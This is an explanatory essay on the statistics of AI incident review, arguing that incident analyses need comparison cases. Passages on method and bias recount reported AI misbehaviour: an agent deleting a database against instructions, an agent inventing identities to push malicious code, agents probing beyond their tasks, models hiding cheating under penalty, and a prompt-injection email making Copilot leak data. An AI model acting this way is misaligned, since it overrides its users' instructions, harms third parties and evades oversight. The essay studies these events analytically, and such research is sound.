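# Using comparison cases in AI incident analysis

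## What AI incident reviews look at, and what they leave out

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Developers, regulators and outside researchers review these events, sometimes individually and sometimes hundreds at a time, to find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. Most reviews end in recommendations. Reviewers often find that most of the harmful deployments lacked some practice, and recommend that other deployments adopt it.

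Suppose reviewers gather 50 incidents, find that in 40 of them nobody outside the developer had tested the system before release, and recommend independent testing. The advice may well be good, but the figure doesn't support it, because it doesn't show how many harmless deployments also skipped independent testing. If 80% of those did too, skipping it was no more common among the incidents than among the harmless deployments.

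### Fifty incidents, three opposite conclusions

A two-by-two table makes the missing information visible.

| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| No independent testing | 40 | not collected |
| Independent testing | 10 | not collected |

The left column holds the cases, which are the harmful events. The right column should hold comparison cases, which are events or deployments from the same population that did not involve the harm. The two rows differ by a practice, called the factor. Failure-only learning draws lessons about prevention from harmful events alone, so it fills the left column and leaves the right column empty.

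A researcher could fill the table's empty cells by finding 100 comparable deployments (similar systems doing similar work over the same months) in which nothing went wrong. Researchers usually summarize such a table with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the factor among the cases divided by its odds among the comparison cases. Here the factor is a lack of independent testing. Its odds among the incidents are 40 to 10, or 4, regardless of what the researcher finds in the comparison deployments.

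| Uneventful deployments without testing | Odds among them | Odds ratio | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80 to 20, or 4 | 1 | Lacking tests has no association with harm |
| 40 of 100 | 40 to 60, or 0.67 | 6 | Lacking tests goes with harm |
| 95 of 100 | 95 to 5, or 19 | about 0.2 | Lacking tests goes with the absence of harm |

The same 50 failures are consistent with all three rows. Collecting more failures would not help, because with 500 incidents, 400 of them from untested deployments, the odds would still be 4 and the right column would still be blank. Any sound estimate of how common testing is among similar deployments would help, even one from a survey unrelated to incidents.

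An odds ratio of 0.2 would associate outside testing with more harm, but it would not show that testing causes harm. Developers may pay for outside testers only when a system is already risky, so the risk would lead to both the testing and the harm. Epidemiologists call this confounding. An odds ratio of 6 could also mislead if developers who skip testing are careless about other things. Comparison cases are therefore necessary for judging whether a measure prevents harm, but they are not enough on their own.

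Reviewers can learn something from the failures alone. Ten of the 50 systems had been independently tested and still did harm, so testing does not guarantee safety, and a close look at those ten might show what the testers missed. But the failures in the left column cannot show how much harm testing prevented in other systems.

### What belongs in the empty column

Several kinds of event can stand on the harmless side of the table, and they are easiest to tell apart by example.

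The incident itself is the simplest thing for a review to look at. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, compares this case with one from the month before, when researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists the Copilot case as a demonstrated capability because no customer losses were documented, and the Replit case as realised harm.

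In a near miss, a hazardous malfunction occurs but a safeguard or luck averts the harm. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents with AI agents, describes one from July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running cyber-security evaluations with internet access deliberately switched on. One agent researched the people who maintain a real open-source project, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused to merge it.

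A false alarm is an event that a person or a monitor flags as dangerous but that review finds was not. At a Baltimore-area high school in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, use the case to show how much depends on what follows the alarm. The school's procedure had no step for a person to confirm the detection, and armed police handcuffed the student. The event was a false alarm about a gun, but for anyone studying the detector it was also an incident. If someone had checked the image first, it might have been only a false alarm.

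An uneventful deployment is a use of an AI system, over a stated period, with no harm, near miss or alarm on record. The lack of a record may also mean that nobody was checking for problems. Almost nobody publishes reports of uneventful deployments. The evaluation that produced the near miss is a partial exception, because the institute reported the total number of runs. There were 122 over four days, and 10 contained unauthorized actions, so the other 112 were uneventful by that measure. A run is smaller than a deployment, but it can serve the same purpose in the table.

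Sources disagree about whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, includes "near harm" as well as harm, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that harm occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents. An analyst who treats every entry from a source with a broad definition as a case therefore mixes events that caused harm with events that nearly did.

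Whether a near miss is a case or a comparison case depends on the question. Someone asking why agents attempt attacks would treat the episode with the maintainer as a case, since the attempt took place. Someone asking what keeps attempts from doing damage would treat it as a comparison case and focus on the maintainer's refusal.

### Which questions need comparison cases

Reviews do several jobs at once, and much of their work needs no harmless deployments at all.

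Reviewers can use logs, messages and witnesses to find out what happened, but finding out why is harder, even for a single event. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated each entry in their study separately for confidence that an autonomous agent acted and confidence in the reason. They gave 13 of the 16 entries a plain "high" for the first, but only one, an economic experiment on pricing agents, for the second. Explanations can also change when the account of what happened does not. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had reached real systems during security exercises. It described this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, though its account of which agents had acted was the same.

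To find what caused an event, investigators compare it with the same event altered in one respect, rather than with other deployments. They can do this by argument or by experiment. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds each incident alongside a matched version that lacks only the hazard, and counts an element of the environment as a cause only if changing that element alone reduces harm. A cause found this way explains that one event. Learning how often the same cause operates elsewhere, and whether removing it would prevent much harm overall, requires looking beyond that event.

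Interpreting a count of harms requires a denominator, such as the number of miles, runs, conversations or deployments in which harm could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If reports double while use triples, and reporting habits stay the same, the systems have become less harmful per use. The number of database entries is also an unreliable count of harms, because an entry may stand for one death or for a great many conversations. When they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated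 number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes a similar approach, adjusting counts by rough proxies for use, with the caveat that a database built on media reports shows patterns of reporting, not true rates. Work of this kind can show whether a harm is growing, but it offers little guidance on what to do. When use rises and harm per use falls, Mengesha and colleagues take this as a sign that existing safeguards are working, but a falling rate doesn't show which safeguard is responsible or rule out that users became more careful.

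Judging which practice prevents harm requires comparing deployments with and without the practice, including, in each group, both those where harm occurred and those where it didn't.

### The gap in published reviews

A published study closely resembles the 50-incident example. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched reports of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database for signs of practices that the EU's AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary US risk-management framework call for. They found no evidence of continuous monitoring in 90.6% of the incidents, of a response plan in 92.7%, or of a data-protection impact assessment in 99.6%. They used these gaps to design a four-phase programme for organisations, which starts with assessment before deployment and emphasises monitoring most. They did not include any deployments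 without incidents in the study.

"Absent" in those figures generally means that an automated search for keywords and other indicators found nothing. A journalist covering a chatbot scandal has little reason to mention an impact assessment, and even less is written about deployments that never made the news. The same search run on 480 harmless deployments would probably find impact assessments in almost none of them, so the odds ratio would be near 1 for reasons unrelated to safety. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing public documentation may reflect limited reporting rather than a failure of governance.

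Mumtaz and colleagues do make one comparison, between the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring and the 456 that came to light from outside. In the first group, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring provision, against 5.3% in the second. Part of that gap comes from the coding rule for the provision, which used the method of detection as one of its inputs. Because all 480 events are incidents, the comparison can offer evidence about how organisations behave around a failure, but not about whether monitoring prevents one. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, and suggest that a matched design, with groups chosen to resemble each other, would strengthen the causal claim.

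Jiao and colleagues are more cautious. They coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, avoided causal claims, and warned that "prevalence" in their results means frequency among reported incidents. But they still tie each of their five policy priorities to a dominant pattern in the data. One priority is to turn off high-risk features for minors by default, including companion-style emotional framing. They base this partly on 146 incidents in which the main failure was over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. The recommendation may be right on other grounds, but the count of 146 has the same weakness as evidence as the count of 40 untested systems. A feature that most products share will appear in many incidents whether or not it causes harm.

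Sidhu and colleagues, writing in July 2026, divide incident analysis into single-incident causal analysis, which reconstructs one event to look for the factors behind it, and aggregate cross-incident analysis, which searches a collection of events for recurring contributors and trends. They give the main goal of both as preventing future incidents, including through better organisational practices. Their open problems for analysis concern the balance between structured fields and free text in incident data, the early signs of emerging risks, and forecasting methods to borrow from other industries. They don't list comparison with deployments that did no harm. They come close when they discuss reporting, where they suggest that reports could reveal whether models lacking certain safeguards are "disproportionately implicated in harm". Judging whether the harm is disproportionate requires knowing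 how many models lack those safeguards overall, and incident reports don't contain that number.

Work from later in 2026 does mention the lack of comparison cases, at first mainly as a disclaimer. In September, Kumar and colleagues wrote that their registry has no figures for total deployments and no matched systems, that successful safeguards are seldom reported, and that their counts cannot measure whether a safeguard works. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how the safeguards performed. In November, Lemieux and Abouzeid wrote that their 18 incidents include no documented negative cases, so they cannot establish whether the conditions they identify are necessary or sufficient for an agent to misbehave.

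Jiang and Colditz, both public-health researchers, go further and collect comparison cases in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), also from November. They argue that incident reports without a defined population at risk yield "neither event rates nor valid comparisons". They gave 200 AI agents the same 18 tasks each and logged everything. In 641 of the 3,600 tasks, an agent probed beyond its assignment, for instance by searching the system outside its task folder. The other 2,959 tasks are the kind of comparison cases that incident reviews leave out. After adjusting for the underlying model, the task and the stage of the work, the odds of probing were about twice as high (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55) once an agent had opened a file it did not need. The study measured behaviour in a test environment, not harm to anyone, and the factor it examined was something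 the agents did of their own accord. None of these studies compares harmful deployments with harmless ones to test a practice that an organisation could adopt, such as independent testing before release.

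## Reconstructing a single incident

The most common kind of review examines one event without comparing it to others. Reviewers work out how the event happened, usually by tracing backwards from the harm through the records. Aviation investigators have long done this with standard lists of possible causes, from a pilot's slip to the airline's habits. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapted the approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as browsers, code and online accounts.

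### From the records to possible causes

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, including its training data, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools). Contextual factors are specific to the job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what it read. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes closest to the harm, in noticing information, understanding it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. "Factor" here means anything that may have contributed to the incident, not only a practice whose effect someone wants to test.

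Each group calls for different records.

| Possible cause | Example | Records that bear on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The scaffolding fails to filter out a malicious instruction | Scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor | An email in the inbox contains hidden commands | User prompts, material the agent read, details of its tools |
| Cognitive error | The agent treats the hidden commands as the user's request | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

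Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help with all three groups, but the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action.

Ezell and colleagues try the scheme on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a crafted email. The public advisories showed that the scaffolding had blocked neither the malicious input nor the outgoing confidential data. They did not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's, or had distinguished them and followed the hidden ones anyway. These two faults probably need different fixes. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the output and the reasoning trace to determine which one occurred.

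Ezell and colleagues write that with that extra material, investigators could identify root causes more precisely, assess Microsoft's patches and "measure residual risk". But one incident isn't enough to measure residual risk, which depends on how many attacks arrive after the patch and how many of them still succeed, because the log of a single successful attack contains neither number.

Full access does not guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI had all the records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. An xAI incident a month later was easier to explain. The company's chatbot, Grok, had been bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI attributed this to one edit of the system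 prompt.

### A hundred incidents coded, one analysed in full

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, by Carnegie Mellon data scientists Walsh and Schulker (2025), uses an accident-analysis method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). The method looks beyond the part that broke to everyone and everything responsible for keeping a process safe. Walsh and Schulker examined 100 entries from the AI Incident Database, including near misses, and found 7 kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, mostly involving mobile machines that failed to keep a minimum distance from something. Losses of freedom and of income or benefits were also common, mainly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services.

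Walsh and Schulker classified the incidents but carried out the full five-step CAST analysis on only one, which involved an algorithm that a health system used to choose patients for a programme of extra care.

The first step was to record the loss, the hazard and the sequence of events. Developers had trained the model to predict future insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. But some groups use fewer essential medical services than they need, so their claims understate how ill they are, and the model scored them too low.

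In the second step, Walsh and Schulker drew a diagram of who directed and informed whom, from administrators and engineers down to patients. They then asked what part each had played. The engineers, who had limited awareness of the medical and social context, had chosen a poor proxy. The administrators had approved it, and the doctors had trusted the scores. In the fourth step, Walsh and Schulker looked for flaws in the whole arrangement. A major one was that nobody received feedback on how the model performed in use. In the last step, they made four recommendations: involve subject experts and diverse panels, predict a better measure of health, publish anonymised results, and consider other ways of dividing the work between doctors and the model.

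The account is convincing, but part of it rests on a comparison. The flaw was discovered because Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which no single patient's file could have revealed. Walsh and Schulker also don't estimate how much harm any of the four recommendations would prevent. They conclude that giving doctors more of the decision would work only if the doctors did not share the model's bias, but by their own analysis, the doctors in this incident had shown a similar one.

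### What one event can settle

With good records, an investigator can establish the order of events, the mechanism that led to the harm and the barrier that failed. Sometimes the investigator can also say that the harm would not have happened without a particular step. In EchoLeak, for example, there would have been no leak by that route without the malicious email.

Reconstructing a single incident cannot show how often the same conditions end well, or how much a fix would reduce harm overall. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after misreading a vague instruction, and a request for confirmation would have stopped it. The value of adding such requests everywhere depends on what share of all mistaken deletions begin with a vague instruction, and what share of those a confirmation would catch. If a third begin with a vague instruction and a confirmation would catch half of those,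 the fix prevents a sixth of all mistaken deletions. The original incident could have happened in the same way whether the fix would prevent nearly all of them or hardly any.

Reconstructing many incidents doesn't supply the missing quantities. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) traces the events between deployment and harm in more than 200 entries from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from these entries, including misuse, AI failures and failures of human oversight, and checked the categories against a random set of 200 incidents. The catalogue is good evidence that harm happens in several ways, and that a measure aimed at one may not prevent the others. But Hoffmann also concludes that "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities", because many of the incidents involve single-purpose systems. Supporting that conclusion would require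 knowing how much systems at each level of capability are used.

### In defence of the single case

People often learn causes from single events, which is a fair argument for incident reconstruction. When an agent with permission to delete a production database deletes it, investigators don't need to study intact databases to see that withholding the permission would have prevented the loss.

Social scientists have a more formal version of the argument, called process tracing. The investigator works out what evidence each rival explanation would leave behind and then looks for it. If hidden instructions hijacked an agent, the log should contain those instructions before the agent's behaviour changed, and its later actions should fit them. If a complete log doesn't contain them, the investigator can reject that explanation. One well-documented case can rule out several rival explanations this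 way without statistics.

This defence holds for many incidents because general knowledge takes the place of comparison cases. Engineers already know that databases rarely delete themselves and that software cannot use a permission it lacks. General knowledge is also enough when the physical cause is obvious, such as a severed brake line.

The defence is weaker when a fix depends on something less predictable, such as a person's attention or a model's training. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on OpenAI models that wrote out plans to cheat on their tasks before cheating. These plans revealed the mechanism, and the remedy that seemed to follow was to penalise the models for reasoning about cheating. The diagnosis was sound, but Baker and colleagues found that strong pressure of this kind can lead models to hide the misbehaviour, making it harder to detect.

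### Judging decisions after the result is known

Reviewers also judge whether a developer's testing was adequate or whether an operator should have heeded a warning, and they usually already know the outcome when they do.

In experiments first published in 1975, Fischhoff (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003) gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups were also told that one of the endings had happened, a different ending for each group, so most of them received a false report. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and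 for a British victory the estimate rose from 33.8% to 57.2%.

The groups also disagreed about which facts mattered. One detail was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, readers who believed that the British had won rated this detail 5.78 on average, while those who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. This may be the more worrying result for incident reviews, because much of reconstructing an incident is picking out the facts that mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points on average.

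Attempts to repeat that second experiment have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 study of 890 people by Chen and colleagues that found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered version with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), covers a much wider literature and finds the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, with no discernible effect from warning people about it. The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular incident review is hard to predict.

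A result can be fair evidence about a decision if it reveals something about the odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ruled this out by telling participants the odds. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision succeeded. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

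This finding has held up better. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, as a real reviewer would. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original study.

In the experiment closest to an incident review, *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. Each reviewer saw one version and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the same care significantly more harshly when the injury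 was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised them by 28. Every patient in the study came to some harm, so the results show the effect of severity but not how reviewers would have rated the same care if the patient had been unharmed.

A bias of that size could spoil even a comparison that includes harmless cases. Suppose testing was inadequate in half of both the harmful and the harmless deployments, which gives an odds ratio of 1. If reviewers who know the results call the testing inadequate in 65% of the harmful deployments and 35% of the harmless ones, the odds ratio is about 3.4.

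### Hiding the outcome

Since warnings don't seem to help, the natural remedy is to keep the outcome from the reviewers. A commentary on PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, recommends that when an independent panel reviews a medical error, it assess the process of care without learning what happened to the patient.

To hide from reviewers whether a deployment caused harm, the organisers of an AI incident review have to mix in files from deployments that ended well. Removing the last page of each file could at most hide how severe the harm was, because reviewers who know that every file comes from an incident database know that every deployment ended badly. The two kinds of file must also look alike. An incident usually leaves behind interviews and a post-mortem, while an uneventful deployment leaves only routine logs, so the organisers would need to cut every record off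 at a comparable point before the outcome and remove whatever people wrote afterwards. Reviewers could then judge whether the testing was adequate or whether an operator should have intervened. A separate team that knows about the harm would still have to trace how it came about.

The harmless files may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under such a rule, records of flagged conversations outlast records of uneventful ones. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer wherever incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. They propose this to help investigators of later incidents, but it would also preserve the uneventful records that a blinded review needs.

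## How case-control comparisons work, and how selection distorts them

A review that compares harmful deployments with harmless ones doesn't have to examine every harmless one. Epidemiologists worked this out while studying rare diseases. In a case-control study, they gather most of the people who have a disease and a much smaller share of those who don't, called "controls" (comparison cases), then look back to see how often each group was exposed to the suspected cause. In *Case-Control Studies*, Breslow traces the design back to at least 1843, when Guy compared the occupations of men with pulmonary consumption with those of men who had other diseases. Interest in the design grew enormously after 1950, when three case-control studies linked cigarette smoking to lung cancer.

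The design can work with very few cases. In 1971 Herbst and colleagues investigated an outbreak of a rare vaginal cancer in young women. The mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, during pregnancy. None of the 32 comparison mothers had taken oestrogen while pregnant. This difference was strong evidence that the drug was a cause.

### Why a small sample is enough

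Of the 50 incidents in the earlier example, 40 came from systems that nobody outside the developer had tested. Suppose the 50 incidents arose among 10,000 deployments, 4,000 of which had no such outside testing.

| | Harm | No harm | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent testing | 40 | 3,960 | 1% |
| Independent testing | 10 | 5,990 | 0.17% |

The odds ratio in this whole population is (40 × 5,990) / (10 × 3,960), or 6.05. Suppose a reviewer keeps all 50 harmful deployments but draws only 100 of the 9,950 harmless ones at random. About 40 of the 100 will be untested and 60 tested, so the odds ratio in the sample is (40 × 60) / (10 × 40), or 6. The reviewer gets nearly the same estimate, with somewhat less precision, without reviewing the other 9,850 files.

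This works because the sampling fractions cancel. If the reviewer takes a share *f* of the harmful deployments and a share *g* of the harmless ones, the odds ratio becomes:

(*f* × 40 × *g* × 5,990) / (*f* × 10 × *g* × 3,960)

Both *f* and *g* appear in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, but they don't cancel in the risks. In the reviewer's sample, 40 of the 80 untested deployments caused harm, which looks like a risk of 50%, and 10 of the 70 tested ones did, which looks like a risk of 14%. Both figures are far too high, and their ratio, 3.5, is also wrong.

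Early critics of case-control studies complained that comparing the histories of sick and healthy people gave no information about rates of disease. Breslow credits Cornfield with the answer. In 1951 Cornfield used Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, to prove that two odds ratios are equal:

(odds of the factor among cases) / (odds of the factor among comparison cases) = (odds of harm with the factor) / (odds of harm without it)

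In the example, the left side, (40/10) / (3,960/5,990), and the right side, (40/3,960) / (10/5,990), both equal 6.05. A reviewer can therefore start from the outcome, look back at the practice, and still learn how the practice relates to the odds of harm.

### From odds to risks

Most people would rather know the risk ratio, which is the risk with the factor divided by the risk without it. The two ratios are related as follows:

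odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − risk without the factor) / (1 − risk with the factor)

When harm is rare, both terms in brackets are close to 1 and the odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio. In the example the risk ratio is 6 and the odds ratio 6.05. Cornfield, in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, reaches the same result from the quantities a case-control study measures. Let *p*₁ be the share of cases with the factor, *p*₂ the share of comparison cases with it, and *P* the overall share of the population with the outcome. The exact risk ratio is:

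*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × [(1 − *p*₁)*P* + (1 − *p*₂)(1 − *P*)] / [*p*₁*P* + *p*₂(1 − *P*)]

As *P* approaches zero, the terms that contain it vanish and leave *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / [(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂], the odds ratio.

The approximation fails when the outcome is common. If 60% of one group and 10% of another have it, the risk ratio is still 6, but the odds ratio is 13.5. Harm in ordinary use may be rare enough for the approximation to hold, but misbehaviour in tests is often too common. In Jiang and Colditz's experiment, agents probed beyond their assignment in 18% of tasks, so an odds ratio from data like theirs will usually exaggerate the risk ratio.

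Analysts can also get a risk ratio directly by changing how they draw the comparison cases. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, gives a hypothetical example of 40,000 people followed for ten years, half of them exposed to a cause of disease. The disease develops in 6,000 of the exposed people and 3,000 of the unexposed.

| Where the comparison cases come from | What the study estimates | Result |
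|---|---|---|
| People still well at the end | Odds ratio | 2.43 |
| Everyone present at the start | Risk ratio | 2.00 |
| People at risk at each moment, in proportion to time | Ratio of rates per person-year | 2.18 |

If the disease were rare, all three methods would give about the same answer. The last is the usual one in modern studies, and it suits AI deployments, which start and stop at different times. But according to *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, drawing controls from those still at risk isn't enough. The factor's effect must also stay constant over the period, and either the factor must stay equally common or analysts must compare only within the same stretch of time. The errors from not meeting these conditions are small in that paper's examples. Still, a safeguard can go from rare to standard within months, so it makes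 sense to compare deployments from the same weeks.

None of these ratios measures how common harm is. The reviewer's 150 files would look the same if the 50 incidents had come from a million deployments instead of 10,000. If skipping tests causes the extra harm, testing would prevent one harm for every 120 untested deployments among the 10,000, but only one for every 12,000 among the million. A developer deciding whether to pay for testers needs to know which figure applies.

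To recover absolute risks, the reviewer needs the sampling fractions or the overall rate of harm. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) gives formulas in which the overall rate is an unknown that the reviewer can't estimate from the sampled data. In 1952, Doll and Hill got the overall rate from government records, which showed that about 937,000 men aged 45 to 64 lived in Greater London and that 1,474 of them died of lung cancer each year. Their study had 539 male lung-cancer patients of that age from Greater London and 932 comparison cases. Of the comparison cases, 119 smoked 25 to 49 cigarettes a day, which scales up to about 120,000 men. Of the patients, 129 smoked that much, which scales up to about 353 deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the men gives 2.95 deaths per 1,000 men a year, compared with 0.14 for non-smokers, a rough figure because it rests on only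 two patients. Counts of AI deployments and harms would allow the same calculation.

### Choosing the comparison cases

The 100 harmless deployments in the example came from the same 10,000 as the incidents, but in a real review it's often unclear which population the incidents came from. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) describes identifying that population as the main challenge in designing a case-control study. Its rule is that cases and comparison cases should represent the same source population, meaning everyone who would have entered the study as a case if they had developed the disease during it.

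Researchers can define the population in advance, for example as all residents of a city, and then try to find every case in it, though they may miss some. Or they can start from the cases that reached them, perhaps at one hospital, and work out who else would have gone there if they had the same disease, though they may define that population wrongly. Reviewers of AI incidents could start from all of one provider's business customers and look for every harm among them, or start from a set of reported incidents and work out which other deployments would have been reported if they had caused harm. If the incidents come from the news, that population includes only deployments whose failures a journalist would have heard about and covered.

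Wacholder and colleagues give the example of male infertility. Men discover that they are infertile only if they try to have children and seek medical help. A study that compared men diagnosed as infertile with men in general could find false associations between infertility and anything that makes men see doctors. The comparison group should therefore include only men who would have sought help if infertile. For the same reason, a reviewer whose incidents all come from companies with a complaints desk should choose harmless deployments, whether near misses or ordinary ones, from companies that also have one.

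The source population doesn't have to represent all AI systems. A study limited to coding agents in banks is valid for those agents. But any exclusion has to apply equally to cases and controls. If a reviewer drops harmless deployments with incomplete logs but keeps harmful ones with incomplete logs, this may create a false association between harm and whatever makes logs complete.

Within that population, the chance of selecting a harmless deployment mustn't depend on the factor being studied. Wacholder and colleagues mention telephone recruitment, which tended to exclude poor people without phones. Relying on volunteers could cause a similar bias in an AI study, because companies proud of their safety work may be more willing to share uneventful logs.

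Wacholder and colleagues add three more principles. Other causes of the outcome shouldn't distort the comparison, information about the factor should be equally accurate in both groups, and the study should yield as much information as it can for its cost. These principles can conflict, and Wacholder and colleagues think some questions can be studied only by violating one of them slightly.

Investigators should record the factor as it stood before the outcome, a point that *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* makes for medical studies. For example, many organisations add monitoring right after an incident. A reviewer who checks a month later would count those deployments as monitored, although they had none when the harm occurred.

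### Sampling from a complete log

The population is easiest to define when a list of it exists. Suppose a company has logged a million agent runs, 30 of which caused harm, and wants to know whether ambiguous instructions contribute to harm. Only an expert reading the log can judge whether an instruction was ambiguous, and a million logs are too many to read.

Epidemiologists would use a nested case-control study. For each harmful run, the company lists the runs that were in progress at that moment and had not yet done harm, and draws a few at random. With four comparisons per harmful run, the expert reads 150 logs. Breslow notes that the same run can serve as a comparison more than once, and that a run drawn as a comparison at noon can become a case if it does harm at one o'clock. Both look odd but are correct. Excluding that run from the noon draw because it later did harm would bias the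 sample, since at noon it was still at risk of doing harm.

Because the company knows how many runs it drew from, it can weight each run by the inverse of its chance of selection and estimate absolute risks. A variant, the case-cohort study, draws one random sample from the whole list at the start and compares every harmful run with the members of that sample that were active when the harm occurred. The same sample can be used to study several kinds of harm, such as data loss and privacy breaches.

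Studies commonly stop at four comparison cases per case. In a later paper of the same series, Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992) report that using more than four usually adds little precision unless the effect is large. If the factor has no effect, one comparison case per case gives half the information that an unlimited number would, and four give 80%. Beyond four, finding more cases, for instance by covering a longer period, helps more than adding comparison cases.

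Sampling saves effort only when the files are laborious to examine. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* makes this point about health records, and describes the case-control design as having limited benefit when the data have already been collected in full. If the company's log has a field that records whether monitoring was on, the company should analyse all million runs.

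### Comparing a deployment with itself

Even with a good list of deployments, the harmful ones may differ from the harmless ones in ways nobody recorded. One way around this is to compare each case with itself at another time, a design epidemiologists call a case-crossover study.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, used this design to study phones and driving. They recruited 699 drivers in Toronto who owned mobile phones and had been in collisions that caused substantial damage but no injuries. They used billing records to check whether each driver had used the phone in the 10 minutes before the collision, and whether the same driver had used it at the same time the day before. Each driver's age, eyesight, temperament and driving skill were the same on both days, so they could not explain a difference in phone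 use.

In the 10 minutes before the collision, 170 drivers had used the phone. In the same period the day before, 37 had, including 13 who used it in both periods. Drivers who used the phone in both periods or in neither provide no information about the effect of calls. That leaves 157 drivers who used it only before the collision and 24 who used it only the day before. Dividing 157 by 24 gives a relative risk of 6.5.

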